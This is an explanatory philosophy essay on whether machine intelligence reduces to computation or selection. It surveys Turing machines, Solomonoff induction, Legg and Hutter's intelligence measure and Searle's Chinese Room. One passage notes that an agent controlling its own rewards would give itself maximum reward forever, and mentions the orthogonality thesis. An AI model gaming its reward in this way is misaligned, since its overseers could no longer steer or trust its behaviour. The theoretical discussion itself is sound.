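# Can machine intelligence be reduced to computation or selection?

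## What would it mean to reduce intelligence to computation or to selection?

Reductionism about intelligence is the view that intelligence is nothing more than some simpler process, usually computation, optimisation or selection. The view applies to both people and machines. If reasoning is just carrying out the right computation, then a computer that carries it out reasons. Opponents reply that such accounts leave something out, such as answering to standards of correctness, grasping what words mean, forming new concepts, having something at stake, or questioning one's own aims. The dispute began about three centuries before the electronic computer was invented. It bears on whether artificial systems can be intelligent in the way people are, and on what aims such systems might have.

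### What counts as a reduction

*Scientific Reduction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes several things philosophers have meant by "reduction". J.J.C. Smart proposed in 1959 that one thing reduces to another only if it does not exist "over and above" the other. Reduction in this sense is a claim of identity. Heat is molecular motion, and intelligence would be computation in the same way. Identifying heat with molecular motion does not deny that heat exists, and most reductionists about the mind also think that thoughts are real.

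Ernest Nagel treated reduction as a kind of explanation. Headaches reduce to physiology once the physical and chemical conditions for having one explain why people have them. In Nagel's model, scientists derive the laws of the higher science from the laws of the more basic one. The two sciences use different terms, so the derivation usually needs "bridge principles" to connect them. For intelligence, these principles would have to connect terms like "believes", "infers" and "has good grounds for" to the states of a machine or to a record of what survived selection. Much of the modern argument is about whether anyone could formulate such principles.

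A reduction can also eliminate the thing being reduced. Doctors who gave up demonic possession stopped talking about demons rather than discovering what they are made of, and chemists did the same with phlogiston. An eliminativist about reason expects people to stop talking about reasons too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a central question in the philosophy of mind is whether reductions of mind to matter identify mental things with physical ones or eliminate them.

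To reduce intelligence fully to computation is to claim both that intelligence is nothing more than computation and that computation fully explains it. A person can accept the first kind of claim without the second. Non-reductive physicalists, for example, hold that every particular episode of thinking is a physical event but deny that the categories of psychology reduce to those of physics.

Proof that an automaton can simulate a system is often mistaken for a reduction of that system to computation. Hilary Putnam, who brought the computational theory of mind into philosophy in the 1960s and later turned against it, describes such a result in *The Project of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the Gifford Lectures. An automaton can simulate, to some fixed accuracy, the behaviour of any physical system that lasts a finite time. This is true of a human being, but also of the air around a wing,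 which engineers understand by treating it as a continuous fluid. Knowing that an automaton could simulate the air adds nothing to their understanding. Similarly, a machine that behaved exactly as a person does would not by itself show that computation explains what the person is doing.

### Intelligence, reason, consciousness and personhood

What a reduction has to explain depends on which of these is at issue, and people often treat arguments about one as arguments about another. According to an Aeon essay on the prospects for artificial minds, even John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, two of the best-known critics of artificial intelligence, make this mistake.

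Most AI researchers now use "intelligence" to mean the capacity to solve problems. Reason also requires drawing conclusions and acting on grounds that one could state and others could challenge. A chess program plainly has intelligence in this sense, but people dispute whether it has any capacity for reason. Consciousness, in its simplest sense, is felt experience, such as the redness of a sunset or the sting of sunburn, though some writers extend the word to cover the way thoughts are about things. Personhood is a moral standing that obliges others to respect a person's choices and allows them to hold the person accountable for those choices. The *Aeon* essay ties this standing to the ability to ask which goals to pursue as well as how to reach them.

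The link between thought and feeling is open to argument. Some people deny that computers are intelligent because computers feel nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* points out that they seem to assume that thought requires feeling. Descartes assumed the converse, that feeling requires thought, when he concluded that animals do not feel because they do not think. Either assumption might be true, but each needs its own argument.

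### Computation, optimisation and selection

Computation is the step-by-step transformation of symbols or states according to a procedure that a Turing machine could carry out. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that the English mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. A head scans one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table specifies what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

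The entry on *Turing Machines* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes one that adds. By convention a row of n + 1 strokes stands for the number n, so 3 is four strokes and 4 is five, with an empty square between the two rows. To add them, the machine

1. rubs out the leftmost stroke,
2. runs right to the gap and fills it with a stroke,
3. runs back to the left-hand end, rubs out one more stroke and halts.

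Nine strokes have become eight, which stand for 7. No step requires knowing what a number is. Most computer scientists nonetheless accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that for any problem people can solve by a mechanical procedure, there is a Turing machine that solves it too.

The classical computational theory of mind builds on this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, its defenders hold that the mind is literally a computing system. They think it has a finite memory rather than an endless tape, and they allow that it may run many processes at once and involve an element of chance.

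Optimisation means searching a set of options for those that score best on a given measure. The textbook example is the travelling salesman, who must visit every city on a list once and return home by the shortest route. The options are the possible tours, and the measure is their length. There are 181,440 different tours of ten cities and about 60 million billion of twenty, so an efficient search method matters. The measure is set outside the search, which does not assess whether the trip is worth making.

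Selection is a process that keeps or discards variants because of their effects. In a colony of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic, the few cells with a gene for resistance survive and multiply. If the same loop of DNA also carries a gene for a yellow pigment, the colony turns yellow as well as resistant. But biologists say that the drug selects *for* resistance only, since the pigment does nothing to keep the cells alive.

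Computation and selection overlap, but each can occur without the other. An adding machine computes without searching through alternatives. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program, discards those whose output fails to match the data so far, and gives more weight to the shorter programs that remain. This method is a form of selection, but no Turing machine could carry it out in full, because no general method can tell in advance which programs will never produce a result. The claim that intelligence is computation is therefore different from the claim that it is selection, though many people make both.

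### Regularities and norms

A regularity is a pattern in what happens, while a norm is a standard by which a thought or an act counts as correct or incorrect. Suppose thirty pupils add 27 and 15, and twenty-nine of them forget to carry the one and write 32. Writing 32 is the regularity in that classroom, but the correct sum is 42, and it would still be 42 if all thirty had made the mistake. Thomas Hobbes made this point in *Of Reason and Science*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), where he wrote that an account is not correct "because a great many men have unanimously approved it".

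The adding machine shows why this is a problem for reduction. If grit jams it at the last step, it halts with nine strokes on the tape. The jammed machine still obeys the laws of physics, so its result is a mistake only as an answer to "what is 3 plus 4?" If a row of n strokes instead stood for n, the same input would mean 4 and 5. The clean machine would then give 8, which is wrong, and the jammed machine would give 9, which is right. The marks and movements are the same under both conventions, so they alone do not determine which machine is adding correctly.

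This does not refute reductionism. A reductionist can say that further facts settle the matter, such as how people use the machine or the effects an earlier process selected it for. But it does show that a reduction must account for the difference between getting something right and merely doing what one does.

### How developers train a language model

The present debate centres on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable values called parameters (trillions of them in the largest models, according to the *Aeon* essay). In pre-training, developers run the network over a vast stock of text. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and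 adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples of the answers the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, people or automatic graders score them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable.

Training of this kind is optimisation, since it raises a score. It is also selection in a broad sense, because changes to the network are kept or lost depending on how they affect the score, although the algorithm adjusts a single network rather than selecting from a population. The finished model then computes. All three reductive descriptions fit the model, but this does not settle whether they describe it completely.

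### From Hobbes to Turing

Hobbes gave an early statement of the reductive view in *Leviathan*, where he says that reason is "nothing but" reckoning, the adding and subtracting of names. In *De Corpore* (1655), he says that adding the ideas of four-sided, equal-sided and right-angled gives the idea of a square. He also treats a syllogism as a sum of three names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes* finds the suggestion intriguing but not very far developed, and one of Hobbes's own examples shows why. Given that all men are animals and that some animals go on four legs, a careless reasoner concludes that some men go on four legs. This conclusion also adds up parts of the premises, but the argument is invalid. Addition needs rules to distinguish valid sums from invalid ones, and Hobbes's description of reasoning as adding does not supply them. The entry also considers it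 over-dramatic to credit Hobbes with launching artificial intelligence.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz took up the idea in 1666 and wanted to put it into practice. In *The True Method* (probably 1677), he argued that mathematicians avoid endless quarrels because they can test a claim on paper. To check that 1,677 times 365 is 612,105, they work with the numerals instead of laying out 365 piles of stones. Leibniz thought that if we had equally exact symbols for all our thoughts, people could settle disputes in any subject by saying "Let us calculate, sir." He added that the calculus would yield only what reasoning can establish from the information experience provides, a qualification that later enthusiasts tended to drop.

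Leibniz also made the most famous early argument against mechanical minds. If a thinking machine were enlarged to the size of a mill, he argued, a visitor walking inside would see parts pushing against parts, and nothing that explained a perception. *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports his conclusion that perception and consciousness cannot be physical processes. This argument is about perception, so it doesn't contradict his calculus, which is about inference. A person can consistently hold that machines could do all our reasoning and experience none of it.

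Julien Offray de La Mettrie scandalised eighteenth-century readers with *L'Homme Machine*, which declared that man is just a machine. The claim lacked an account of how such a machine could have come about without a designer. Charles Darwin offered one in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variations, and those that help their bearers to survive and breed become common. Darwin later extended this account to human mental powers. This made possible a second kind of reduction, which appeals to a history of selection instead of the procedure Hobbes had appealed to.

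Turing made the idea of a procedure exact in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), which compares a person doing sums, whose memory is limited, to a machine with a finite number of conditions. The paper then describes a universal machine, which can imitate any other such machine when given a coded description of it, and proves that no such machine can answer certain well-defined questions in every case. In 1950 Turing applied computability to the mind–body problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* recounts. The 1950 paper replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a machine conversing by text could pass for a human being. Turing meant success to count as evidence of human-level intelligence, but he did not intend failure to prove that a machine lacked it.

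### The three camps

Present-day reductionists hold that reason is nothing more than computation, optimisation or the product of selection. The *Aeon* essay, which is hostile to them, counts Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky among them. For Yudkowsky, decision theory and the rules of probability together capture reason completely. Most reductionists conclude that machines can reason, or will once they have enough computing power and data.

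Their critics fall into two groups. Some deny that machines can reason. Searle's Chinese Room, a descendant of Leibniz's mill, is meant to show that running a program never amounts to understanding. Dreyfus argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and needs, which computers lack. (That argument sits near the edge of the group, since somebody might one day build a machine that has both.)

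Other critics hold that machines could reason even though reason is not reducible. Drawing on Kant and Hegel, the *Aeon* essay argues that reasoning includes revising one's concepts and aims in ways that no algorithm for finding the best option can capture, yet it urges people to build machines that do this. These positions are consistent, just as mints can make coins even though metallurgy does not explain why a coin is worth a pound. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes that "some artificial computation is thought" and "all thought is computation" are logically independent claims, so a person can accept the first and reject the second.

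Evidence about what machines can do therefore affects the two groups of critics differently. If a machine gave good reasons, and dropped a conclusion when it met a better argument, that would count against the view that machines cannot reason. It would be consistent with the view that reason is irreducible and that machines can have it. A reductionist who cited such a machine as support would still have to show that computation or selection explains what makes its reasons good.

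## Why think that intelligence is nothing more than computation and optimisation?

Reductionists often start by observing that some things are defined by what they do, whatever they are made of. One mousetrap is a sprung bar on a piece of wood, and another is a plastic box with a door that drops shut. Both are mousetraps because they catch mice, and anything else that does this is one too. Functionalism applies the same idea to the mind. On this view, a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its causal role: what brings it about, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour results.

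Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for functionalism in 1967. Some philosophers then held that pain simply is a certain brain state. Putnam argued that if they were right, every creature that feels pain, including octopuses and any extraterrestrials, must be capable of that same physical state, which he thought very unlikely. Philosophers call this the argument from multiple realisation, because it depends on the claim that different physical states can play, or "realise", the same mental role.

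Engineers have built computers from relays, vacuum tubes and transistors, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, apart from their speed. If thinking is like running a program, it doesn't require the brain's chemistry, just as arithmetic doesn't require silicon.

Functionalism doesn't by itself imply that thinking is computation, since a mousetrap has a causal role and computes nothing. The reductionist has to add that the roles that make up a mind are computational. Multiple realisation can also be used against reductionism. In 1974 the philosopher Jerry Fodor used it to argue against reducing psychology to physics, because if one mental state has many physical forms, no simple principle connects the two. Putnam later used it to argue against identifying mental states with computational states. Two people who share a belief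 may run different programs, just as they may differ in their chemistry, and in that case no single computational state is the belief.

### The argument from simulation

Another argument relies on simulation and doesn't depend on a theory of mental states. The brain is a physical system, and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system to any desired accuracy. A sufficiently accurate simulation of a mathematician's brain would answer every question as she would. Anything that can answer questions that way is intelligent, so a computer could be intelligent by running the right program.

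The premise about simulation has good support. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that a Turing machine could in principle compute every law of standard physics. Chaotic systems are hard but not impossible to compute. Quantum computers can find some answers faster than ordinary computers, but an ordinary computer could find the same answers given enough time. Where physics gives only probabilities, a Turing machine can compute them.

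Critics dispute the step from behaviour to intelligence, often by pointing out that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Reductionists reply that thinking is more like arithmetic than weather, because a simulated addition gives a real sum. Even if they are right, it follows only that some computation would be intelligent. We can know that a process can be simulated, as in Putnam's example of the air around a wing, without knowing which of its features matter.

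### Symbols and search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed that intelligence requires a "physical symbol system" in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (published in 1976). Such a system combines physical patterns, called symbols, into expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions.

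An expression designates an object if the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. In a chess program, for example, a stored expression designates the white queen's position if that position affects the program's choice of move through the expression. Some expressions designate processes, and the system interprets them by carrying out those processes.

Newell and Simon's main hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient resources for general intelligence. By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to show general intelligence. They compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which doctors use to decide what kind of cause to look for, and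 stressed that their hypothesis could be false.

Newell and Simon's evidence came partly from working programs. The Logic Theorist, which they wrote with J.C. Shaw in the 1950s, proved 38 of the first 51 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on logic. Other evidence came from psychology. They recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, and drew on these records in designing a program called the General Problem Solver. They also argued that the hypothesis had no serious rival, since neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks.

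The claim about rivals has become much less plausible. A large language model gets its abilities from parameters that training adjusts, rather than from hand-written rules. If researchers analysed such a network and found nothing in it that worked as a designating symbol, this would be strong evidence against the claim that intelligence needs symbols, even though the network runs on a digital computer. It would not count against the broader claim that intelligence is computation, because neural networks compute too.

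Newell and Simon also hypothesised that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. To have a problem, they said, is to have a test for solutions and a way of generating candidates. In chess, any player can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that directly produces a winning strategy. A player therefore has to generate possible moves and use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to judge how promising they look. For Newell and Simon, a system is intelligent to the extent that it generates good candidates early.

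They thought this also solved a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*, which asks how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is. A person can recognise an answer without knowing how to produce one. But a search also needs a "problem space", a way of representing the situations it moves through, and Newell and Simon said in the lecture that researchers were still working out how a system comes up with one.

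### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

Two decades earlier, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had described problem-solving as a process of selection that did not require symbols. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, argues that producing answers is trivial. His example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which he could code in 73 binary digits. Each molecule in a cubic centimetre of air turns left or right when it collides with another, so its path spells out a string of binary digits. Ashby calculated that the molecules spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might also write it, along with any number of false equations. As she learns mathematics, she stops writing the false ones, so she becomes less productive but more selective. Ashby concluded that a genius is remarkable for "the discrimination with which the possibilities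 are winnowed".

Ashby argued that a machine can outdo its designer because selection can happen in stages. He was answering the objection that a machine can only select what its designer built it to select. Suppose he knows of two plumbers and chooses one, which is one bit of selection. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which takes 15.6 bits. His small selection has led to a much larger one, much as a stoker shovelling coal can drive a whole factory.

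Ashby had built a simple machine, the homeostat, that worked this way. It had four connected units, each with a needle that was supposed to settle at the centre. Whenever the needles were unstable, the machine switched its own internal settings among about 300,000 random combinations until one brought the needles back to the centre. Ashby had supplied the combinations but did not know which would work.

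Blind search could take far too long. If a problem has a thousand parts with a hundred options each, there are 100^1000 combinations to try. But if each part can be settled separately, 100,000 trials are enough, which would take just over a day at one per second. Ashby thought that social and economic problems often had largely independent parts, though he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately.

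Ashby's argument shows at most that a selecting machine could do what intelligence does. He said explicitly that he was not inquiring into intelligence's "real" nature, so a reductionist who cites him has to add the claim that intelligence is nothing more than selection.

### Dennett's tower

Ashby noted a close formal similarity between his machine and Darwinian selection. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built an account of the mind, the Tower of Generate-and-Test, around this similarity. *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) describes the tower's four floors.

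- *Darwinian creatures* adapt only through mutation and natural selection.
- *Skinnerian creatures*, named after the behaviourist B.F. Skinner, also learn by trial and error during their lives.
- *Popperian creatures*, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, try out actions internally and discard the bad ones before acting.
- *Gregorian creatures*, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use social tools, above all language.

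Each floor keeps the cycle of variation and selection but makes it faster or safer. Dennett remarks in *Kinds of Minds* that trial and error works well "as long as you are not killed by one of your early errors". A Popperian creature can avoid this because it uses information it carries about the world to filter out the worst options. Dennett compares this to a pilot learning in a flight simulator, but adds that the filter needn't replicate the world, since reading a book about emergencies would also help. Evidence that animals do something similar includes experiments from the 1930s and 1940s in which rats explored a maze that held no food. When experimenters later added something the rats valued, these rats found it sooner than rats new to the maze.

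Dennett concluded that competence comes before comprehension. Evolution produced wings without understanding flight, and the Turing machine in the previous section adds without knowing what a number is. On this view, understanding develops late and is built from many simpler abilities that involve no understanding. If this is right, reason never had to enter the history of life from outside.

The tower is only a sketch of how this could have happened. Dennett admitted that the four kinds of creature were caricatures and that he had said too little about how evolution could get from one floor to the next. The Popperian filter also has to contain accurate information, so a complete reduction would have to explain what makes something inside an animal accurate or inaccurate about the world.

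### Solomonoff induction

The mathematical version of the reductive case has fewer gaps because it defines an ideal learner exactly. Solomonoff's method of prediction, outlined in the previous section, works as follows.

1. Write everything the learner observes as a string of 0s and 1s.
2. List every program that could produce such a string, and give each one a starting weight of 2^(−length). A program five bits long gets 1/32, and one six bits long gets 1/64.
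3. As each new bit arrives, discard the programs whose output does not match the string so far.
4. To predict the next bit, add up the weights of the surviving programs that give a 1, and compare the total with that of the programs that give a 0.

Suppose the string so far is 01010 and only two programs are consistent with it. One is five bits long and prints 01 for ever. The other is nine bits long and prints 01010 followed by endless 0s. The weight for a 1 is 1/32 and the weight for a 0 is 1/512, so the method puts the odds of a 1 next at sixteen to one, a probability of about 94%. If the next bit is 0, the shorter program is ruled out and only the longer one remains.

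The weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable when several fit the evidence. Legg and Hutter use a question from intelligence tests to show why some such principle is necessary. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everybody says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those first four terms, and its fifth is 58. Both answers fit the evidence, so the preference for 10 must be based on something else.

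Solomonoff proved that if the string comes from any computable source, even one that involves chance, the method's predictions converge on the true probabilities. The learner needs no prior knowledge of physics, grammar or anything else. Many reductionists therefore regard the method as the ideal that all intelligence approximates, even though no machine can carry it out in full. Critics object that it predicts bits without forming concepts such as "water" or "planet".

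### Scoring intelligence

Prediction alone achieves nothing, so Legg and Hutter added action. Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, define intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turn this into a number. An agent, written π, takes actions in an environment, written μ, which sends back observations and rewards. The total reward in any environment is at most 1. The agent's intelligence is

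Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every computable environment, so simple environments count for more than complex ones.

An example with two environments shows how the weighting works. Agent A does well in the simple environment and badly in the complex one, and agent B does the reverse.

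| Environment | Weight | A's reward | A's points | B's reward | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (K = 2) | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.4 | 0.100 |
| Complex (K = 5) | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 1.0 | 0.031 |
| Total | | | 0.228 | | 0.131 |

B has the higher average reward, 0.7 against 0.5, but A is considerably more intelligent on this measure. The complex environment's program is three bits longer, so that environment counts for only an eighth as much as the simple one. A would still score higher than B if it earned no reward in the complex environment. B's perfect performance there looks like a narrow talent on this measure, because B misses a pattern that is much easier to describe.

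The same thing happens to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It is superb in one fairly complex environment and useless elsewhere, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have been followed by reward and usually repeats the best one. Programs that remember more of their history or look further ahead rank higher still. This is roughly the order most people would expect.

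Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, is the most intelligent on the scale. At every step it considers all the environments that fit its experience so far, weights them as Solomonoff did, works out every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable in Turing's sense, so someone who accepts the measure has accepted that intelligence is optimisation, but not yet that it is computation.

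Although Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional", their measure also differs from functionalism because it counts only results and ignores how a system's internal states interact, which functionalists care about. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every answer in an impossibly large table, and most people feel that it would not be intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that if such a machine succeeded in enough environments, they would not care how it did so. They say the same about understanding, which matters to them only where it affects performance. Counting only results makes the definition clear and easy to apply to any system, but it gives people little reason to change their minds if they think intelligence depends on how a system reaches its answers.

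The weighting is harder to defend. The "no free lunch" theorem implies that if every possible problem counts equally, no method does better on average than any other. Legg and Hutter avoid this by giving simple environments more weight, so their account depends heavily on whether that preference is justified. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to success in decisions across many environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

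Simplicity also depends on the programming language, because an environment with a short description in one language may have a long one in another. Legg and Hutter answer that changing languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable choices. But even three bits can make an eightfold difference, as in the example above. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that the ranking can depend entirely on the choice of language, and concluded that the measure is subjective. I think this is the most damaging objection to the measure as a definition, though a test with a fixed, sensible language could still be useful. Nobody can compute the measure exactly, so Legg and Veness had already worked on how to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

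### From reward to prediction

In the 2021 paper *Reward Is Enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at DeepMind, proposed that maximising reward is sufficient to explain perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities that researchers usually study separately. A squirrel that needs nuts, for instance, has to recognise them, climb to them, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels away. If the environment is rich enough, pursuing one simple goal will require all of these abilities.

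This was only partly right as a prediction about how engineers would build capable machines. Language models acquired most of their early abilities by predicting text, and developers added reinforcement learning afterwards. But training a network to predict is also optimisation, so the success of language models is evidence against the claim that reward is the only route to intelligence, but not against the wider view that some form of optimisation is enough. The paper also says more about which abilities an agent needs to maximise reward than about whether a learner could acquire them in a reasonable time.

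In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that living things are literally computers, and that intelligence grows out of their need to predict the world, themselves and one another. One of his experiments starts with thousands of short strings of random bytes, some of which work as instructions. A computer repeatedly joins two strings, runs the result as a program and separates them again. No score rewards copying, but after millions of rounds, strings that copy themselves appear and take over. The experiment supports the claim that selection can arise from computation without a designer. It doesn't show that the same process leads to reasoning. For that, the book relies on broader arguments about evolution, brains and language models.

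Other researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) distinguish "realists", who think intelligence is one universal capacity, from "pluralists", who think it is a collection of abilities with no common scale. Their main example of realism is AIXI. To illustrate pluralism, they use desert ants, which find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. This works in a featureless desert but would fail in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Realists would say that ants and people solve the same problem of finding a route in different ways, while pluralists would say that the shared problem exists only in the observer's description.

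When larger models improve on many tests at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see improvement on those particular tests. Pluralism has its own difficulty, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, and calling something intelligent conveys very little. Pluralists can still accept that each ability is a computation, but they disagree with realists about whether a single measure, such as Legg and Hutter's, could capture them all.

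### What follows for machines and their aims

If the realist version of the reductive view is correct, intelligence is a quantity, and machines and people belong on the same scale. A machine that is less intelligent than a person needs more of something it already has. Reductionists of this kind tend to expect more computing power and better training to close the remaining gaps. People need not rank highest on the scale. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

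On this view, a machine's goals are specified separately from its intelligence. Ashby imagined a machine for solving social problems whose users would specify fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. The machine would then search for an arrangement that met these conditions, without assessing whether they were the right ones. Newell and Simon likewise measured intelligence by success at stated ends. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment supplies the rewards. They explain that the agent must not control them, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

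On Legg and Hutter's scale, an agent can earn the same score by curing a disease as by spreading it, if the two environments are equally complex and reward it equally. This separation of ability from aims underlies the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It also leaves the reductionist to explain cases such as a person who stops halfway through a project because she realises it was never worth doing. She may be reasoning very well, but she loses reward on this scale unless the environment happens to reward her for changing her mind.

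## Can running a program amount to understanding?

Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good its answers are. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, the program answers no, although the story never mentions this. Some researchers thought the program literally understood the story and also explained how people understand stories. Searle called this view "strong AI".

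Searle imagines himself in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, but people pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He doesn't know that the batches are background information about restaurants, a story, and some questions about it, or that the symbols he passes back are answers. His answers become as good as a native speaker's. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program that answers questions about stories, but he doesn't understand the story. He concludes that the computer doesn't understand it either.

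He restated the argument in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990):

1. Programs are purely formal. They consist of rules for manipulating symbols (syntax).
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The Chinese Room is meant to support the third premise. Another reason for it, given in Southern Illinois University Edwardsville's course notes on Searle, is that the same formal system can have endlessly many interpretations.

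The philosopher David Chalmers answered Searle's argument with a parody: recipes are purely formal, cakes are crumbly, and syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. The parody's argument fails because following a recipe, unlike the recipe itself, is a physical process with physical effects. Running a program is also a physical process, so Searle's third premise has to be that no such process is enough for semantics. Only the Chinese room story supports that premise.

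### The systems and robot replies

Some of Searle's critics say that he is only one part of the system in the room, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He argues that he would then contain the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

But parts of a person can do things that the person can't. A woman's visual system uses the slight difference between the images in her two eyes to work out how far away a cup is, even if she knows no geometry. So Searle's ignorance of Chinese is weak evidence about whether a process running inside him understands it. He adds that the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which, but his critics would dispute this. He fairly objects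 that their only ground for saying the system understands is that it gives the right answers, when the point at issue is whether right answers are enough.

The robot reply puts the computer in a body, with a camera to see and limbs to act. Searle says its defenders concede that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some he sends out move the legs. He doesn't know this and still only follows rules. Searle's answer again infers what the whole system understands from what the man understands.

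Searle argues that even a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain would not understand Chinese. He imagines a man carrying out the simulation by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, and says that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He thinks the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity without its power to cause thoughts.

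Searle doesn't deny that machines can think. He says that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He also grants that the room's answers are perfect, so his argument doesn't imply any limit on what a computer can do. If he is right, the room could score highly on Legg and Hutter's scale without understanding anything.

### Does a wall run a word processor?

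In the Chinese Room, Searle assumes that the man is running a particular program. In his address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he argued that whether something is running a program depends on how an observer describes it. The molecules in a wall, he said, move in so many ways that some pattern among them matches the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that the Chinese Room had shown that "semantics is not intrinsic to syntax", and that he was now arguing that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". If he is right, the wall is a computer too, so calling the brain a computer explains nothing.

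In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam had sketched a proof of a similar claim, that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. For example, an automaton might alternate between two states, A, B, A, B. Light, heat and gravity from outside keep changing a rock, so its exact physical condition never repeats. If we call its conditions in four successive minutes s1, s2, s3 and s4, we can define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4". The rock has then gone through A, B, A, B, and the laws of physics took it from each state to the next.

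By the same argument, anything that behaves outwardly like a given automaton with inputs and outputs also has that automaton's inner organisation. Putnam concluded that functionalism would reduce to behaviourism.

Chalmers replied in 1996 that an automaton's rules also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. A turnstile is locked until someone inserts a coin, and it locks again after someone pushes through. It follows these rules even on a day when nobody comes, because a coin *would* have unlocked it. Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock did during the four minutes, not what it would have done otherwise.

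Chalmers recognised that this wasn't quite enough, because a rock with a dial and a reliable internal clock could satisfy the "would have" conditions for any automaton that takes no input. He therefore also required each part of the program's state to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and those parts to affect one another as the rules specify. A device with just twenty on–off switches has 1,048,576 possible states and must be disposed to enter the correct next state from each one, so almost nothing meets this condition by accident.

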